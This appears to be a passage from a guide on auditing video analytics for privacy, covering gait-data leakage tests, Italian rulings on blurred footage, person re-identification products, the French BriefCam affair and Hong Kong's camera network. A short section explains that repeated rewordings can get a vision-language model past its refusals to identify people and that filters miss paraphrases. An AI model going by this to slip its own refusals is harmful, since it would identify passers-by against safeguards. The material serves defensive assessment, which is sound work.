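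A bigger difference is that most people on a street are not in any gallery. The software then has to recognise that a passer-by is unknown, an ability that closed-set tests do not measure. If 20,000 people crossed a square in a day and a gait system wrongly matched 1% of them with someone on a watchlist, staff would receive 200 false alerts, perhaps to find one person. The MIRAGE experiments do not measure this error rate, so they cannot show whether a gait watchlist would be usable.

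Laboratory clips are also unusually clean. Each skeleton comes from a depth sensor at close range, while a street camera has to estimate joints from an ordinary picture, with people walking in front of each other and winter coats hiding their hips. The researchers separated training from test clips by camera and not by date, so the results don't show whether the software would recognise someone a month later in different shoes. Carr and colleagues scored the two gait recognition networks on the same indoor clips, so the same limits apply, and the scores of 76% and 55% are not estimates of how well gait recognition works outdoors. Estimating that would require footage of thousands of people walking, filmed by ordinary cameras on different days.

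This suggests that identification on a street is harder, but more footage of each person could make it easier. The clips used to train MIRAGE last at most 300 frames, about ten seconds at 30 frames a second, whereas a camera can film the same commuter every morning for months, and an attacker can combine the recordings. The virtual reality study also suggests that longer recordings help, since 100 seconds of movement were enough to distinguish tens of thousands of people, although headsets measure positions far more precisely than a street camera.

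Some places are also more like the laboratory than a street. The people who work at a depot with 40 employees form a closed set, as do those who use the side entrance of a small block of flats. An investigator also has a closed set if ticket records show that the right person must be one of 30 passengers. An operator with cameras in such places should take the 43% and 49% figures as a serious warning.

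### Blurred faces in Trento and Milan

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has decided two cases in which operators claimed to have anonymised street video. Both concern blurring, but part of the reasoning also applies to skeletons.

The city of Trento took part in MARVEL, an EU-funded research project. According to *Italy*, a news report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the project used the city's existing security cameras, added microphones in the streets, and used software to look for events that could endanger public safety. FBK, a research foundation that worked on the project, said these included fights, vandalism, drug dealing and overcrowding. It also said the recordings could not be used for facial recognition or for listening to conversations, because its algorithms automatically made faces and voices unidentifiable. MARVEL's own report, *E2F2C Privacy preservation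 mechanisms*, also describes software meant to protect personal data on devices close to the cameras and microphones.

On 11 January 2024 the Garante ruled that the city had broken data protection law in MARVEL and in a second project, PROTECTOR, which concerned threats to places of worship. It fined Trento €50,000. *Italian Data Regulator Slams EU-Funded AI Projects* (Asokan, 2024) reports that the authority considered blurred faces inadequate because clothing or body shape could still identify people. The Garante also objected that the voices in the recordings could reveal personal information. The city had known about these weaknesses but still rated the risk of identification as low.

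FBK's statement may well have been accurate, but it covered only facial recognition. The legal test is whether anyone can identify the person by any reasonable means.

Besides inadequate anonymisation, Caso (2024), in *Verso una città smart e dispotica?*, lists three other failings: the city had no legal basis for the processing, told the public too little and carried out no impact assessment. The Garante ordered the city to delete the data and kept the fine low because it accepted that the city had acted in good faith. Almost two years later, two city councillors were still asking the mayor whether the data had been deleted, in a written question titled *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (Comune di Trento, 2025).

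*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025) cites the Trento decision and explains the reasoning. It concerns AMAT, a company owned by the city of Milan, which used two cameras to count pedestrians, bicycles and cars. To check the counts, AMAT stored video for a week after blurring faces and number plates, and kept some clips for the whole project. The Garante held that the blurred video was still personal data because people could be identified from their build, clothing and position in the scene, from details supplied by press reports or witnesses, from the camera's location (outside a doctor's practice, for instance), or by following them from one camera to another.

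AMAT had argued that it could not hide the whole body, because the model needs the human outline to learn what a pedestrian looks like. The Garante called this irrelevant to whether the data were anonymous. In both this case and MIRAGE, some of the information the software needs for its task also identifies people.

According to DLA Piper's *Personal data anonymization and the risk of the DPO being an executor* (2025), AMAT was fined €9,000, and one of its breaches was a sign telling passers-by that it anonymised the footage. A sign that calls footage "anonymous" may therefore be a violation in itself if the operator hasn't tested the claim.

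Converting people to stick figures, as in recent German police trials, removes clothing and most of the visible build but keeps limb proportions and all contextual information. A neighbour may be able to identify a stick figure that arrives at a clinic at 8:40 every Tuesday without using gait recognition. A leakage test like the one for MIRAGE doesn't measure this risk, so the operator has to limit times and places separately.

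The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes. They propose three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate one individual's record, link it to other data or infer something about the individual from it. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. Skeleton data will probably fail the first criterion, because all joint positions under one track number belong to the same person. The result of the further analysis will then depend on whether someone can use the data to single that person out.

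The risk of re-identification need not be zero, but Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that it must be insignificant, and that a contract forbidding re-identification carries less weight than a legal prohibition. If someone has the attacker's resources, a 43% success rate is hard to call insignificant.

The answer can also differ between organisations. A station operator that keeps ordinary CCTV for 31 days can look up the recording from the same moment, so for it the skeletons almost certainly remain personal data, however good the anonymiser is. Under the draft, a supplier that analyses the skeletons on the operator's behalf must adopt the operator's perspective, so it cannot call them anonymous merely because it has no access to the CCTV. An independent university that receives the skeletons for its own research might be able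 to treat them as anonymous.

### What to require in a leakage test

A buyer can commission a small version of the MIRAGE test with volunteers. If 40 people each contribute 10 test clips, guessing would correctly identify the person in about 10 of the 400 clips. If the clips are independent, guessing would get 17 or more right in fewer than one test in thirty. Even a small test can therefore reveal a substantial leak, although it cannot prove that there is none. The contract should require the following.

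1. The test uses the data that the system really stores or sends, from the buyer's own cameras and at the settings intended for daily use. A result for 25 joints from a depth sensor says little about 17 joints from a ceiling camera.

2. Volunteers appear on at least two days, in different clothes and shoes, with one day for training the attacker's model and the other for testing it. Some volunteers should be missing from the gallery, so that the test also shows how often the software mistakes a stranger for someone it knows.

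3. The supplier gives the tester the anonymiser, and the tester runs both frozen and adaptive attackers, including at least one network designed for gait recognition. The report gives the highest success rate next to the rate for guessing.

4. The tester first runs the same attackers on the raw data. If they fail there as well, a low score after anonymisation may only mean that the attackers were poor.

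5. The report includes action recognition on the same anonymised data, using the model that the buyer will operate. Otherwise the supplier could demonstrate privacy at one setting and accuracy at another.

6. Results are broken down by person, with the most exposed volunteer's rate alongside the average.

7. The tester also checks whether software can tell that two clips show the same person, and whether it can infer attributes such as sex or a health condition. MIRAGE reduced a matching program from 67% accuracy to 50%, which is pure chance for a yes-or-no question, but that program was a frozen attacker. The buyer should ask for an adaptive one.

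8. The contract sets the highest acceptable identification rate before the test begins, and requires a new test whenever the supplier changes the pose estimation or the anonymiser. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess the likelihood of re-identification periodically, since data that resist this year's attackers may not resist next year's.

If a system fails the test, the simplest remedy is often to store less data. The fall detector on the platform needs about three seconds of joint positions and doesn't need to send them anywhere. An attacker can't train a model on joint positions that the system has already deleted, so keeping only a short buffer on the device may protect people better than anonymising an archive.

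## Checking how a person is followed from camera to camera

A fall detector can delete its joint positions after three seconds because staff only need to know where to go. But when someone abandons a suitcase, they may be at the other end of the station by the time the alarm goes off. Security staff want to find the owner before clearing the platform, so the software has to keep some description of that person and look for a match on other cameras.

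Following a person from camera to camera is called person re-identification. It goes further than action recognition because it singles out one traveller among thousands, but it needs neither a name nor a police watchlist. A product for detecting bags or fights may therefore include it even if the supplier truthfully says the product has no facial recognition.

### From a track number to a template

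Within one camera's view, a tracker only has to link boxes that nearly overlap from one frame to the next. Between cameras there is no continuous path, so the software has to go by what the person looks like. The man who left the suitcase disappears at the top of the stairs and turns up half a minute later in the ticket hall, seen from behind and in different light.

The software goes back to the moment he put the suitcase down and crops the image to show only him, from head to shoes. A neural network turns this crop into a template. The software does the same for people other cameras filmed around that time, and ranks them by how similar their templates are to his. It can drop anyone who couldn't have covered the distance in time. An operator then picks him out of the top candidates, or the software accepts the best match by itself if the score is high enough. Repeating the search from each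 new sighting produces his route through the station.

The gallery in this search contains images of anyone who walked past the cameras. Developers train the network on pictures of many people from several cameras, and it learns which features help tell them apart. A green jacket helps a lot, but hair, broad shoulders or a stoop can too.

Some single-camera trackers also compute such templates to find the right person again after a crowd has passed in front. A buyer who sees "appearance features" or "ReID" in a tracker's specification should ask whether the templates ever leave that camera.

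Attribute-based tracking describes people in words instead. An operator looks for "man, green jacket, backpack, white shoes", and the software returns everyone who fits. Each attribute is common, but the combination may not be. Suppose half of the travellers are men, 1 in 20 wears a green jacket, 1 in 5 carries a backpack and 1 in 10 has white shoes. If these attributes are independent of each other, the share of travellers with all four is

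$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{2000}$$

In a station with 4,000 people, about two would fit, and the time and direction of travel would probably be enough to tell them apart.

### How often the software finds the right person

Researchers test re-identification by giving the software a picture of a person and having it search for that person in a gallery of pictures from other cameras. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person. A second measure, mean average precision, also reflects how far down the list the person's other pictures appear. If the gallery contains three pictures of the person and the software ranks them first, third and sixth, the precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average for this search is 0.72, although it counts as a full success for Rank-1.

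*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) describes a model that ranked the right person first in 96.5% of searches on Market1501, a standard dataset. The figure was 87.7% on CUHK03 and 86.8% on the more difficult MSMT17. Bad light can cause odd mistakes, as when a baseline model in the same work matched someone to the dark silhouette of a different person on a bicycle.

Errors add up along a route. If the software is right 86.8% of the time at each change of camera and always follows the top match, it will follow someone correctly through five changes only about half the time (0.868⁵ ≈ 0.49, assuming independent errors). After a mistake, it follows a stranger. An operator who checks every step can prevent this, but has to look at more pictures of uninvolved people.

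*SCORE* (2026) classes all three of these datasets as "cloth-consistent", meaning that each person keeps the same clothes on. Other datasets are used to test software on people who change clothes. According to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026), PRCC contains 221 people with two outfits each, and LTCC has 152 people, some with as many as 14 outfits. DeepChange comes from a real surveillance system with 17 outdoor cameras and covers 1,121 people. *MINER* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the software must match a person in one outfit to the same person in another, wherever the dataset provides such pairs.

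Recognising people after they change clothes, a task that *Thinking Before Matching* calls "highly challenging", matters for privacy because the software has to rely on the body or the face instead of clothing. The bibliography of *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) includes methods based on facial features, predicted gait and the outline of the body. *MSP-ReID* (2026) also tries to handle changes of hairstyle. A supplier that advertises good results after a change of clothes is therefore also admitting that its templates contain information about the body or the face.

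### Veritone Track

The best-known commercial example is Track, made by the American video analytics company Veritone. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (May 2025) reported that 400 customers were using it, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had started using it in August 2024. A user specifies body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and Track looks for matching people in recorded video. It can also assemble a timeline of one person's movements across different places. The video can come from body cameras, drones, doorbell cameras or YouTube.

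Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said Track was meant to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The company maintains that Track uses no biometrics, a claim Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* had reported in October 2024.

 

Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, calls Track a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the relevant parts of a video. That is a fair account of what it does for a detective with a witness description and 200 hours of recordings.

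The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagrees that Track only saves time. Its attorney Nathan Wessler argues that no police officer could have done such a search by hand, and that police may now search video they would previously have ignored. He accepts that "biometric" usually refers to things that don't change, such as a face or a gait, but says that body size blurs the distinction and that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same to the software every day. He considers the result "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

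The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Veritone's algorithm can't be used to track people by skin colour. MIT Technology Review gave a more precise account, in which a company spokesperson said that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart but doesn't let users search for it. The search menu therefore doesn't list everything the software measures, which weakens Veritone's position.

Some criticism of Track goes further than the evidence. Futurism wrote that customers were using it in places that ban facial recognition. MIT Technology Review found it unclear whether this was happening, and Steelberg would not name any cases. Track was clearly designed to work where face searches are illegal, and most American definitions of biometric data exclude clothing, but neither fact proves that a police force has used it to get around a ban.

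In 2025, Track worked only on recordings, and Steelberg said a live version was less than a year away. Another American company now advertises live alerts of this kind.

### Flock's search for people

Flock Safety is known for cameras that read number plates, but its search tool FreeForm also finds people. On the product page, *Flock FreeForm*, the company gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example and offers alerts "when your suspect appears".

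404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported in July 2026 that police had used Flock to search for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which police started from a description of behaviour, using loitering labels to pull up footage of people in cars and on foot.

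Whether cameras sold for vehicles can do this depends on the model. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* says that searching for people requires a full video camera, not a plate reader. Flock sells such a camera, the Condor, which can zoom in on passers-by. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes people who watched exposed Condor streams and saw a man rollerblade past one camera and then, minutes later, another. The viewers recognised him themselves, so the episode shows what the cameras capture but not whether the software can match a person across them.

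The plate readers may come to do more than read plates. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in 2026 that they take only a "static picture" of a car. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* points out that Flock had spent a year promoting a free software update to give all of them live video, and that police in Dunwoody, Georgia, had switched it on. The Dunwoody messages show that a supplier can change what a camera does remotely. They don't show that FreeForm worked on those cameras, and live video is not the same as a search for people.

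Flock Safety's defence resembles Veritone's. Its article *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) says that the search relies on clothing, accessories and associated vehicles, "not biometric data", and is not designed to identify a specific person. The same article describes hospital guards using the search to "identify and track a reported threat" across the property in real time. The two statements are compatible only if identifying someone means finding out their name.

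The logged searches also go beyond clothing, with terms such as "heavy-set male" and, as Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) reports, "male with tattoos". One search began with "white woman", although Flock blocks some search terms related to race, so the block either came later or missed this search.

TechRadar also describes a watch list, which lets an officer mark part of a city and have the cameras look for a description such as "person wearing scrubs". This resembles live facial recognition, but with a description instead of a photograph, and a search for scrubs would flag many people near a hospital.

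### The French railway's search for bag owners

SNCF, the French national railway, tested software for the suitcase problem in a project called Prevent PCP. La Quadrature du Net describes the project as an EU-funded public contract whose suppliers included Atos and ChapsVision. In 2024 the trial covered 100 cameras at the Gare du Nord and 70 at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and 87 at Saint-Charles station in Marseille.

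SNCF had classified the technology as non-biometric early on. A heading in its heavily redacted *PREVENT PCP* (2021) describes tools for following people as "hors traitement biométrique" (involving no biometric processing). La Quadrature du Net's complaint to CNIL, *Réclamation au titre de la loi No 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978* (2024), counters this by citing an SNCF presentation that lists "re-identification of the owner" as a step in the process. One of the project's goals was to help staff find owners who were still in the station.

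The complaint argues that detecting abandoned bags singles people out, which is weak because "person leaving a bag" is only a category. Its argument about following the owner is much better. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an operator that stores biometric data to detect someone entering "another area" aims to identify that person uniquely. SNCF's software was meant to detect bag owners as they entered other areas, so it meets the purpose test if the data are biometric.

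A jacket and a backpack can be enough to find someone in the same station ten minutes later. La Quadrature therefore goes too far in inferring that re-identification would be impossible without characteristics specific to one person. SNCF's assurance doesn't settle the matter either, because it excluded only characteristics "strictly" specific to one person, which leaves room for build and hair. A list of what the templates contained would do more to resolve the dispute than either side's definition.

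SNCF told passengers that it was only evaluating algorithms for statistical purposes, and relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. In its complaint, La Quadrature cites a 2022 decision in which the Conseil d'État held that developing a system for police purposes already falls under the rules for police data. Those rules require a basis in law, so legitimate interests are not enough. If the same reasoning applies to SNCF's security service, SNCF needed a basis in law even for a trial.

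The complaint also argues that cleaners, conductors and guards can report abandoned bags without software. This is a reasonable objection to automatic bag detection, but a weaker one to the search for the owner, because a cleaner who finds a suitcase doesn't know who left it.

### Does it matter that clothes change?

Suppliers have a good argument for treating clothing differently from faces, because people can change their clothes. A template of Monday's outfit is of little use on Friday, and no government keeps a database of clothing to compare it with. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act also make this distinction, allowing police to follow someone by their red scarf without triggering the rules on biometric identification.

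The argument depends on the template containing only information about clothing. Nothing prevents a network that receives a picture of the whole person from using the body too, and Track and FreeForm show that a search can include body size and build even when the supplier emphasises clothes. Templates based on gait would last even longer.

The other difficulty is how long a person can be followed by their clothing. Most people wear the same coat from when they leave home until they return, which is long enough to link a front door, a clinic and a workplace. A winter coat, Wessler's example, extends this to weeks.

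A single identification is also enough to link a person's name to the whole route. Suppose the man with the suitcase passes 12 cameras between 8:02 and 8:40 and uses a registered travel card at 8:05. Anyone with access to both records can tell who he is and where he was for all 38 minutes. They can make the connection a week later if the route is still stored. Changing clothes limits how long the software can keep finding someone, but it doesn't erase what the operator has already recorded.

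### What an assessor should check

The assessor should first establish what the template contains. A supplier's description is not enough, so the assessor should also ask which data the developer used to train the model. Training on PRCC or LTCC suggests that the developer wanted it to recognise people after they change clothes. A test with ten volunteers can then check the answer. If all ten wear identical overalls, caps and face masks, software that uses only clothing should pick the right person about one time in ten. Next, the volunteers put on their own clothes, walk past one camera, swap outfits and walk past another. Software that relies on clothing will follow the outfit to the wrong person. If the software still follows the right person, the template contains something about the body.

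Retention periods need to be checked separately for crops, templates, routes and the original video. Deleting templates achieves little while the video remains, because the software can compute them again. Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs* gives a retention period of 30 days for the Texas town's plate readers and video cameras. In August 2026 Flock cut its default to seven days, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. But the ACLU notes that customers can get longer periods just by asking, so the period to check is the one in the contract.

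The assessor should also count the cameras that one search can reach, including those of other organisations. Addison has only 20 Flock video cameras, but Flock's customers can search one another's cameras where both sides allow it. A search for the owner of a suitcase needs only the cameras in that station. The contract can set this limit, and the system should log every camera that someone adds. The assessor can test the limit by having a volunteer walk a known route past the boundary.

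Finally, the assessor should find out whether an operator can start a search by uploading a picture. If so, someone could take a photograph from a named social media profile and search for that person across the network. The software would then be finding a known individual, even if it never examined the face. The assessor can test this by uploading a picture of a volunteer taken on another day in different clothes. Staff looking for the owner of a suitcase only need to start from the footage of the person who put it down, so the buyer can ask the supplier to remove the upload function.

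## Checking whether a product can also recognise faces

When an operator uploads a photograph to search for someone, the software may match clothes or faces, and the screen can look much the same either way. Suppliers often sell object search, behaviour alerts and facial recognition as parts of one product, so whether it can recognise faces may depend on a licence or a setting. Police may lawfully combine these functions in some places, such as the German state of Hesse. Elsewhere, a buyer has to make sure that the product doesn't include facial recognition, even if it is not in use.

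BriefCam is a video analysis product from an Israeli company that Canon owns. According to CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*, a December 2023 audit of one French installation, it has three main modules, which search recordings, send live alerts and produce statistics. The search module includes facial recognition. An operator adds a photograph to a watchlist, and the software looks for that face in the video.

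"We don't have facial recognition" can mean several things, and they differ in how easily someone can reverse them.

| Why the function is unavailable | Who can bring it back | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A setting disables it | A local administrator | The setting, its history and the accounts that can change it |
| The licence excludes it | The supplier, with a new licence | The licence, and whether the face software is still on the server |
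| The installed version doesn't contain it | The supplier, with an update | The installed files and the update terms |
| The computer is too weak to run it | Anyone with the budget for a graphics processor | The spare computing capacity |

### The BriefCam affair in France

The French police began using BriefCam in 2015, and the gendarmerie, France's second national police force, followed in 2017. Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024), in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo*, a report by three government inspectorates, found that both forces wanted to get through recordings faster and had not asked for facial recognition. The supplier added it in a 2018 update and switched it on by default, without drawing users' attention to it. The inspectors date the update to November, but CNPP dates it to April. The function accepts up to 500 photographs and compares their templates with those of the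 faces in the video.

On 14 November 2023, the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the police had been using the software illegally and in secret. It also reported that more than a hundred municipalities had equipped their police with it (Conerardy and Estanol, 2024, *Intelligence artificielle et videosurveillance entre controverses et defis juridiques*). CNIL opened an investigation, and the Interior Ministry ordered the inspectorates' inquiry.

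Eight days after the disclosure, the administrative court in Caen ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities on the Normandy coast, to delete the data it had collected with BriefCam. The Conseil d'État overturned that order on appeal in December 2023. But in January 2025, the administrative court in Grenoble ruled against the town of Moirans over its use of the same software.

The inspectors found that the two national forces had used BriefCam at least 563 times and had run one face search. That search came after the riots of summer 2023, when investigators uploaded photographs of suspected rioters, including some from the police's criminal records database. The software found some of these people in street footage, but the footage didn't show them taking part in the destruction, and the police didn't arrest them.

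CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024*, published in December 2024, held that this search was illegal. A gendarmerie unit had told CNIL that the function was closer to a search for similar appearance, since it also accepted a picture of someone from behind. CNIL was not persuaded, because an internal document seemed to confirm that investigators had used it to search for a face.

CNIL also held that the ministry had broken the law by not preventing the use of a function that was on by default. A written reminder was not enough. The head of the national police had sent one in February 2023, but the gendarmerie had not.

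CNIL gave the ministry two months to block facial recognition in all such software. It suggested disabling the function through an administrator account and setting up an automatic alert in case anyone reactivated it. Ideally, the ministry would use a version without the function. BriefCam had announced a licence without facial recognition in December 2023, and according to Duthe and colleagues, Canon stopped including facial recognition in the software it sold in France from January 2024.

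CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) summarises the results for the public. CNIL found no live facial recognition by the ministry's services, and no facial recognition at all in the eight municipalities it inspected. It still sent formal notices to six of them for other breaches, such as using software to detect parking offences or gatherings automatically, which is generally illegal in France.

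These findings do not rule out other face searches. Duthe and colleagues relied on what the police units told them. They said they could not check the computers because BriefCam's log went back only 365 days and, according to the supplier, did not record which functions people used. The supplier's statement is doubtful, because the log that CNPP examined had entries for the creation of face watchlists. CNIL could not check the gendarmerie unit's equipment either, because the unit had removed it in March 2024, two months before the inspection.

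### What an audit could establish

CNPP, a French safety and security organisation, examined the two BriefCam servers of Cœur Côte Fleurie in December 2023. The municipalities commissioned the audit themselves after the Caen ruling because they wanted evidence that they had not used facial recognition. The method is still worth copying because CNPP checked the same fact in several places.

The face menu was missing from the operators' screen. Three background services for facial recognition were not running, and someone had changed three settings from their default values. The folder for face images was empty, and the database contained no active face watchlist. Together, these observations are good evidence that facial recognition was off on the day of the audit.

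These checks are weaker evidence about the past. The log contained one face watchlist, which an IT department account had created on 28 February 2023 and deleted eight seconds later. CNPP concluded that nobody had actively used facial recognition in the previous 365 days, and a list deleted that quickly looks more like a test or a mistake than part of an investigation. But the entry suggests that the function was still on in February. If so, someone must have switched it off before December 2023, and CNPP does not establish who did so or when. Log entries from before December 2022 had expired.

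Someone could also have altered the log. The administration screen offered no way to edit it, but two database accounts did, and their passwords appeared in the server's event logs. The log alone therefore could not rule out tampering, though this doesn't mean that any took place.

CNPP could not try a face search because the servers had stopped importing video after an abrupt shutdown and restart. Half a day of help from the supplier did not fix them. An auditor should therefore visit while the system is working and try a face search, even though the product is not supposed to allow one.

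### What suppliers and officials say they could add

Even a good audit describes only one version of a product, and the supplier may offer more than that version includes. Jusquiame (2026), in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, reported in October that the municipal police in Toulouse had tested software from the French company Orasio in a trial that ended on 1 February 2026. The software detects, classifies and tracks people and vehicles. The city has 710 cameras and 43 people to watch them.

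In May 2025, Orasio's co-founder Florian Fournier described on television a future in which the law allowed the police, in an extreme case such as terrorism, to check live whether a person in a photograph was walking past a street camera. "Yes, we're ready from a technological point of view," he said.

Fournier was talking about what his company could do, so his remark doesn't show that the version in Toulouse could match faces, let alone that the police used it that way. But it means the main obstacle was legal, since France's 2023 law on video analytics at large events excludes facial recognition. A city that tests such software should ask whether face matching would require a new product, a new licence or only a different setting.

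Hong Kong's police have already taken this step, which officials had talked about from early on. In January 2024, a senior official defended a plan for 2,000 new cameras as common practice around the world, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Hong Kong to install 2000 more CCTV cameras in 2024* (2024). A month later, the police commissioner would not rule out facial recognition (RTHK, 2024). *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition* (Ma, 2024) reports that by July, when the pilot scheme had 15 cameras, Security Secretary Chris Tang was calling facial recognition "a natural trend".

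In October 2025, the network had almost 4,000 cameras, and its AI monitored crowds and read number plates. Tang told lawmakers that the technology "will naturally be applied to people", according to PhilSTAR Life's *Hong Kong to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025). Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026) reports that the police activated facial recognition on 16 November 2026, when the network had more than 5,000 cameras, and that it is due to have 60,000 by 2028. A correct description of the network in October 2025 as a tool for monitoring crowds and reading number plates would have been out of date 13 months later.

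An officer of at least inspector rank must authorise the Hong Kong police's use of facial recognition, and the force keeps the data for up to 180 days, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). Zhao (2026) reports in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* that the police also told the state-run Global Times that officers would review whatever the system flags.

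*香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a digest of local press reports, adds that in an October trial the police found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half after the person was reported missing. According to the digest, the police also said that facial recognition will not run on every camera because computing power is limited. This is a weak limit, since a larger budget would remove it.

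According to the same digest, the police can also apply the function to video from other organisations, and they plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. The police could then run facial recognition on video from a mall that has never bought it. An audit therefore has to cover every system that receives the video, including those owned by other organisations.

### When there is no face module to find

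Most of CNPP's checks relied on facial recognition having its own menu, services and folder. A vision-language model, like the one Sethupathy and colleagues tested, needs none of these. The same network that answers "Has anyone fallen?" would also process a question about who somebody is, so facial recognition would not appear as a separate item in a list of installed modules.

Such a model could recognise a celebrity whose face it learned from captioned pictures during training, or it could read the name on a badge. For an ordinary passer-by, the more relevant method is for an operator to supply a photograph and ask whether the same person appears in the video. The photograph then serves as a gallery with one entry, so typing the search as a question does not exempt it from the AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification.

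Without a module to remove, the buyer has to rely on refusals, filters and access rules. Developers can train a model to refuse, as OpenAI did for requests to identify people in photographs when it introduced image input for GPT-4 in 2023. But refusals are rarely complete. Suppose a model refuses 98% of such requests and an operator tries 50 different wordings. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is

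$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A refusal rate of 98% is less safe than it sounds, even though the answers the model does give may be wrong. An update can also change the rate. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the supplier or operator can retrain it to stop refusing.

Filters block certain questions before they reach the model, or certain answers before they reach the operator, but people can ask for the same thing in other words. A filter that blocks "Who is this?" may let through "Show me other clips of the man in this picture".

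Access rules are more dependable because they don't require software to interpret a sentence. A fall detector needs only a fixed list of questions, which the supplier can write in advance. If operators can't type their own questions or upload pictures, they can't ask who someone is. The assessor then only has to check who can edit the list.

A buyer who does need free-text questions can test the model with 20 volunteers. Each walks past a camera and provides a portrait taken on another day, in different clothes. The tester uploads one portrait at a time and asks, in a dozen different wordings, which of the 20 clips shows that person. Guessing would be right one time in 20. If the model does much better, the tester blurs the faces in the clips and repeats the test. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the model was using faces.

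### What to inspect

The following checks apply to any video analytics product, with or without a separate face module.

1. Installed modules. The supplier lists every program, background service and AI model on the servers, and the assessor compares the list with the order. Deliveries can contain more than a city can lawfully use. Huawei gave Valenciennes cameras and analysis software free of charge, and CNIL found a number-plate reader among the functions, which the city could not lawfully use to answer police requests, according to The Connexion's *French city warned over 'intrusive' use of CCTV to check number plates*.

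2. Licence. The assessor reads the licence on the server as well as the contract, and asks which functions a different licence would unlock and whether the supplier can change it remotely.

3. Configuration history. For every setting that affects facial recognition, the operator should be able to show each change since installation, with the date and the account. If the software keeps no such history, the operator can export the settings every month and store the copies elsewhere.

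4. Access logs. The system sends a copy of each entry to a server that its own administrators can't edit. The log has to show who uploaded a picture and what they searched for. With a free-text model, this means the full question, any image and the answer. The operator should keep the log for longer than the interval between audits.

5. Updates. The contract requires the supplier to announce new functions and deliver them switched off. Duthe and colleagues count about 50 versions of BriefCam since 2013, or roughly five a year, so an annual audit could miss several. The assessor should repeat the main checks after each update that adds functions or replaces an AI model.

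6. Who can change the setting. Most BriefCam users in the French police were also its administrators, so the person who wanted a face search could often have enabled it. Someone who does not run searches should control the setting, and an alert about any change should go to a person outside the control room, such as the data protection officer.

Finally, the assessor uploads a photograph of a volunteer who has just walked past a camera and tries to find them by their face, first with an operator's account and then with an administrator's. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

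### Are logs and the law enough?

Suppliers can reply that people can misuse any tool, that the law already punishes misuse, and that logs show who is responsible. They could also argue that removing a function because someone might abuse it makes no more sense than removing the zoom from a camera.

The BriefCam affair gives this argument some support. Disclose had described facial recognition as "actively used", but the inspectors and CNIL found only one illegal search, which led to no arrests. Duthe and colleagues call facial recognition a "false problem" in this case. They point out that street footage is often too poor for it and that robbers tend to cover their faces.

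But the law was a poor safeguard while the software was in use. The ministry took eight years to settle which legal rules applied to BriefCam. During that time, investigators never mentioned the software in their case files, so judges and defence lawyers had no chance to object. The logs could not fill in the missing record, because most had expired by the time anyone asked for them. In Hong Kong, the law did not stop the police from activating facial recognition, and the police say that connecting mall cameras to the network complies with privacy law.

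Logs and legal bans are useful, but they work best when the face search function is hard to reach. A buyer with no lawful use for face searches loses little by removing the function. French investigators told the inspectors that BriefCam was no less useful to them without face searches, though they would be interested in them if the law allowed. In one assault case, they found the attacker through a distinctive two-coloured T-shirt, which a city camera recorded again almost ten days later.

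## Following an alert to a named person

Removing face search from a video analytics product does not stop anyone from running the footage through another system. Once a fight detector draws attention to a clip or a place, staff and police officers can find out a person's name with tools that the detector's supplier has never seen.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it | What can end the chain |
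|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software applies a label such as "loitering" | The supplier and the operator, who choose the behaviours and time limits | A shorter list of behaviours |
| Viewing | Someone in the control room opens the clip | The operator | Blurred faces, or a decision to dismiss the alert |
| Stop | Staff or police approach the person and may ask who they are | The officers and their employer | Sending a first-aider instead of an officer |
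| Search | An investigator compares a face from the clip with a database | The police and the authority that runs the database | Early deletion of the clip, or strict rules on access to the database |
| Record | The name goes into a log, a fine or a prosecution file | Police, inspectors and prosecutors | A rule against recording people who did nothing wrong |

Either a stop or a search can produce a name on its own. A supplier's promise that its software identifies nobody covers only the first row.

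### What the software looked for at Willesden Green

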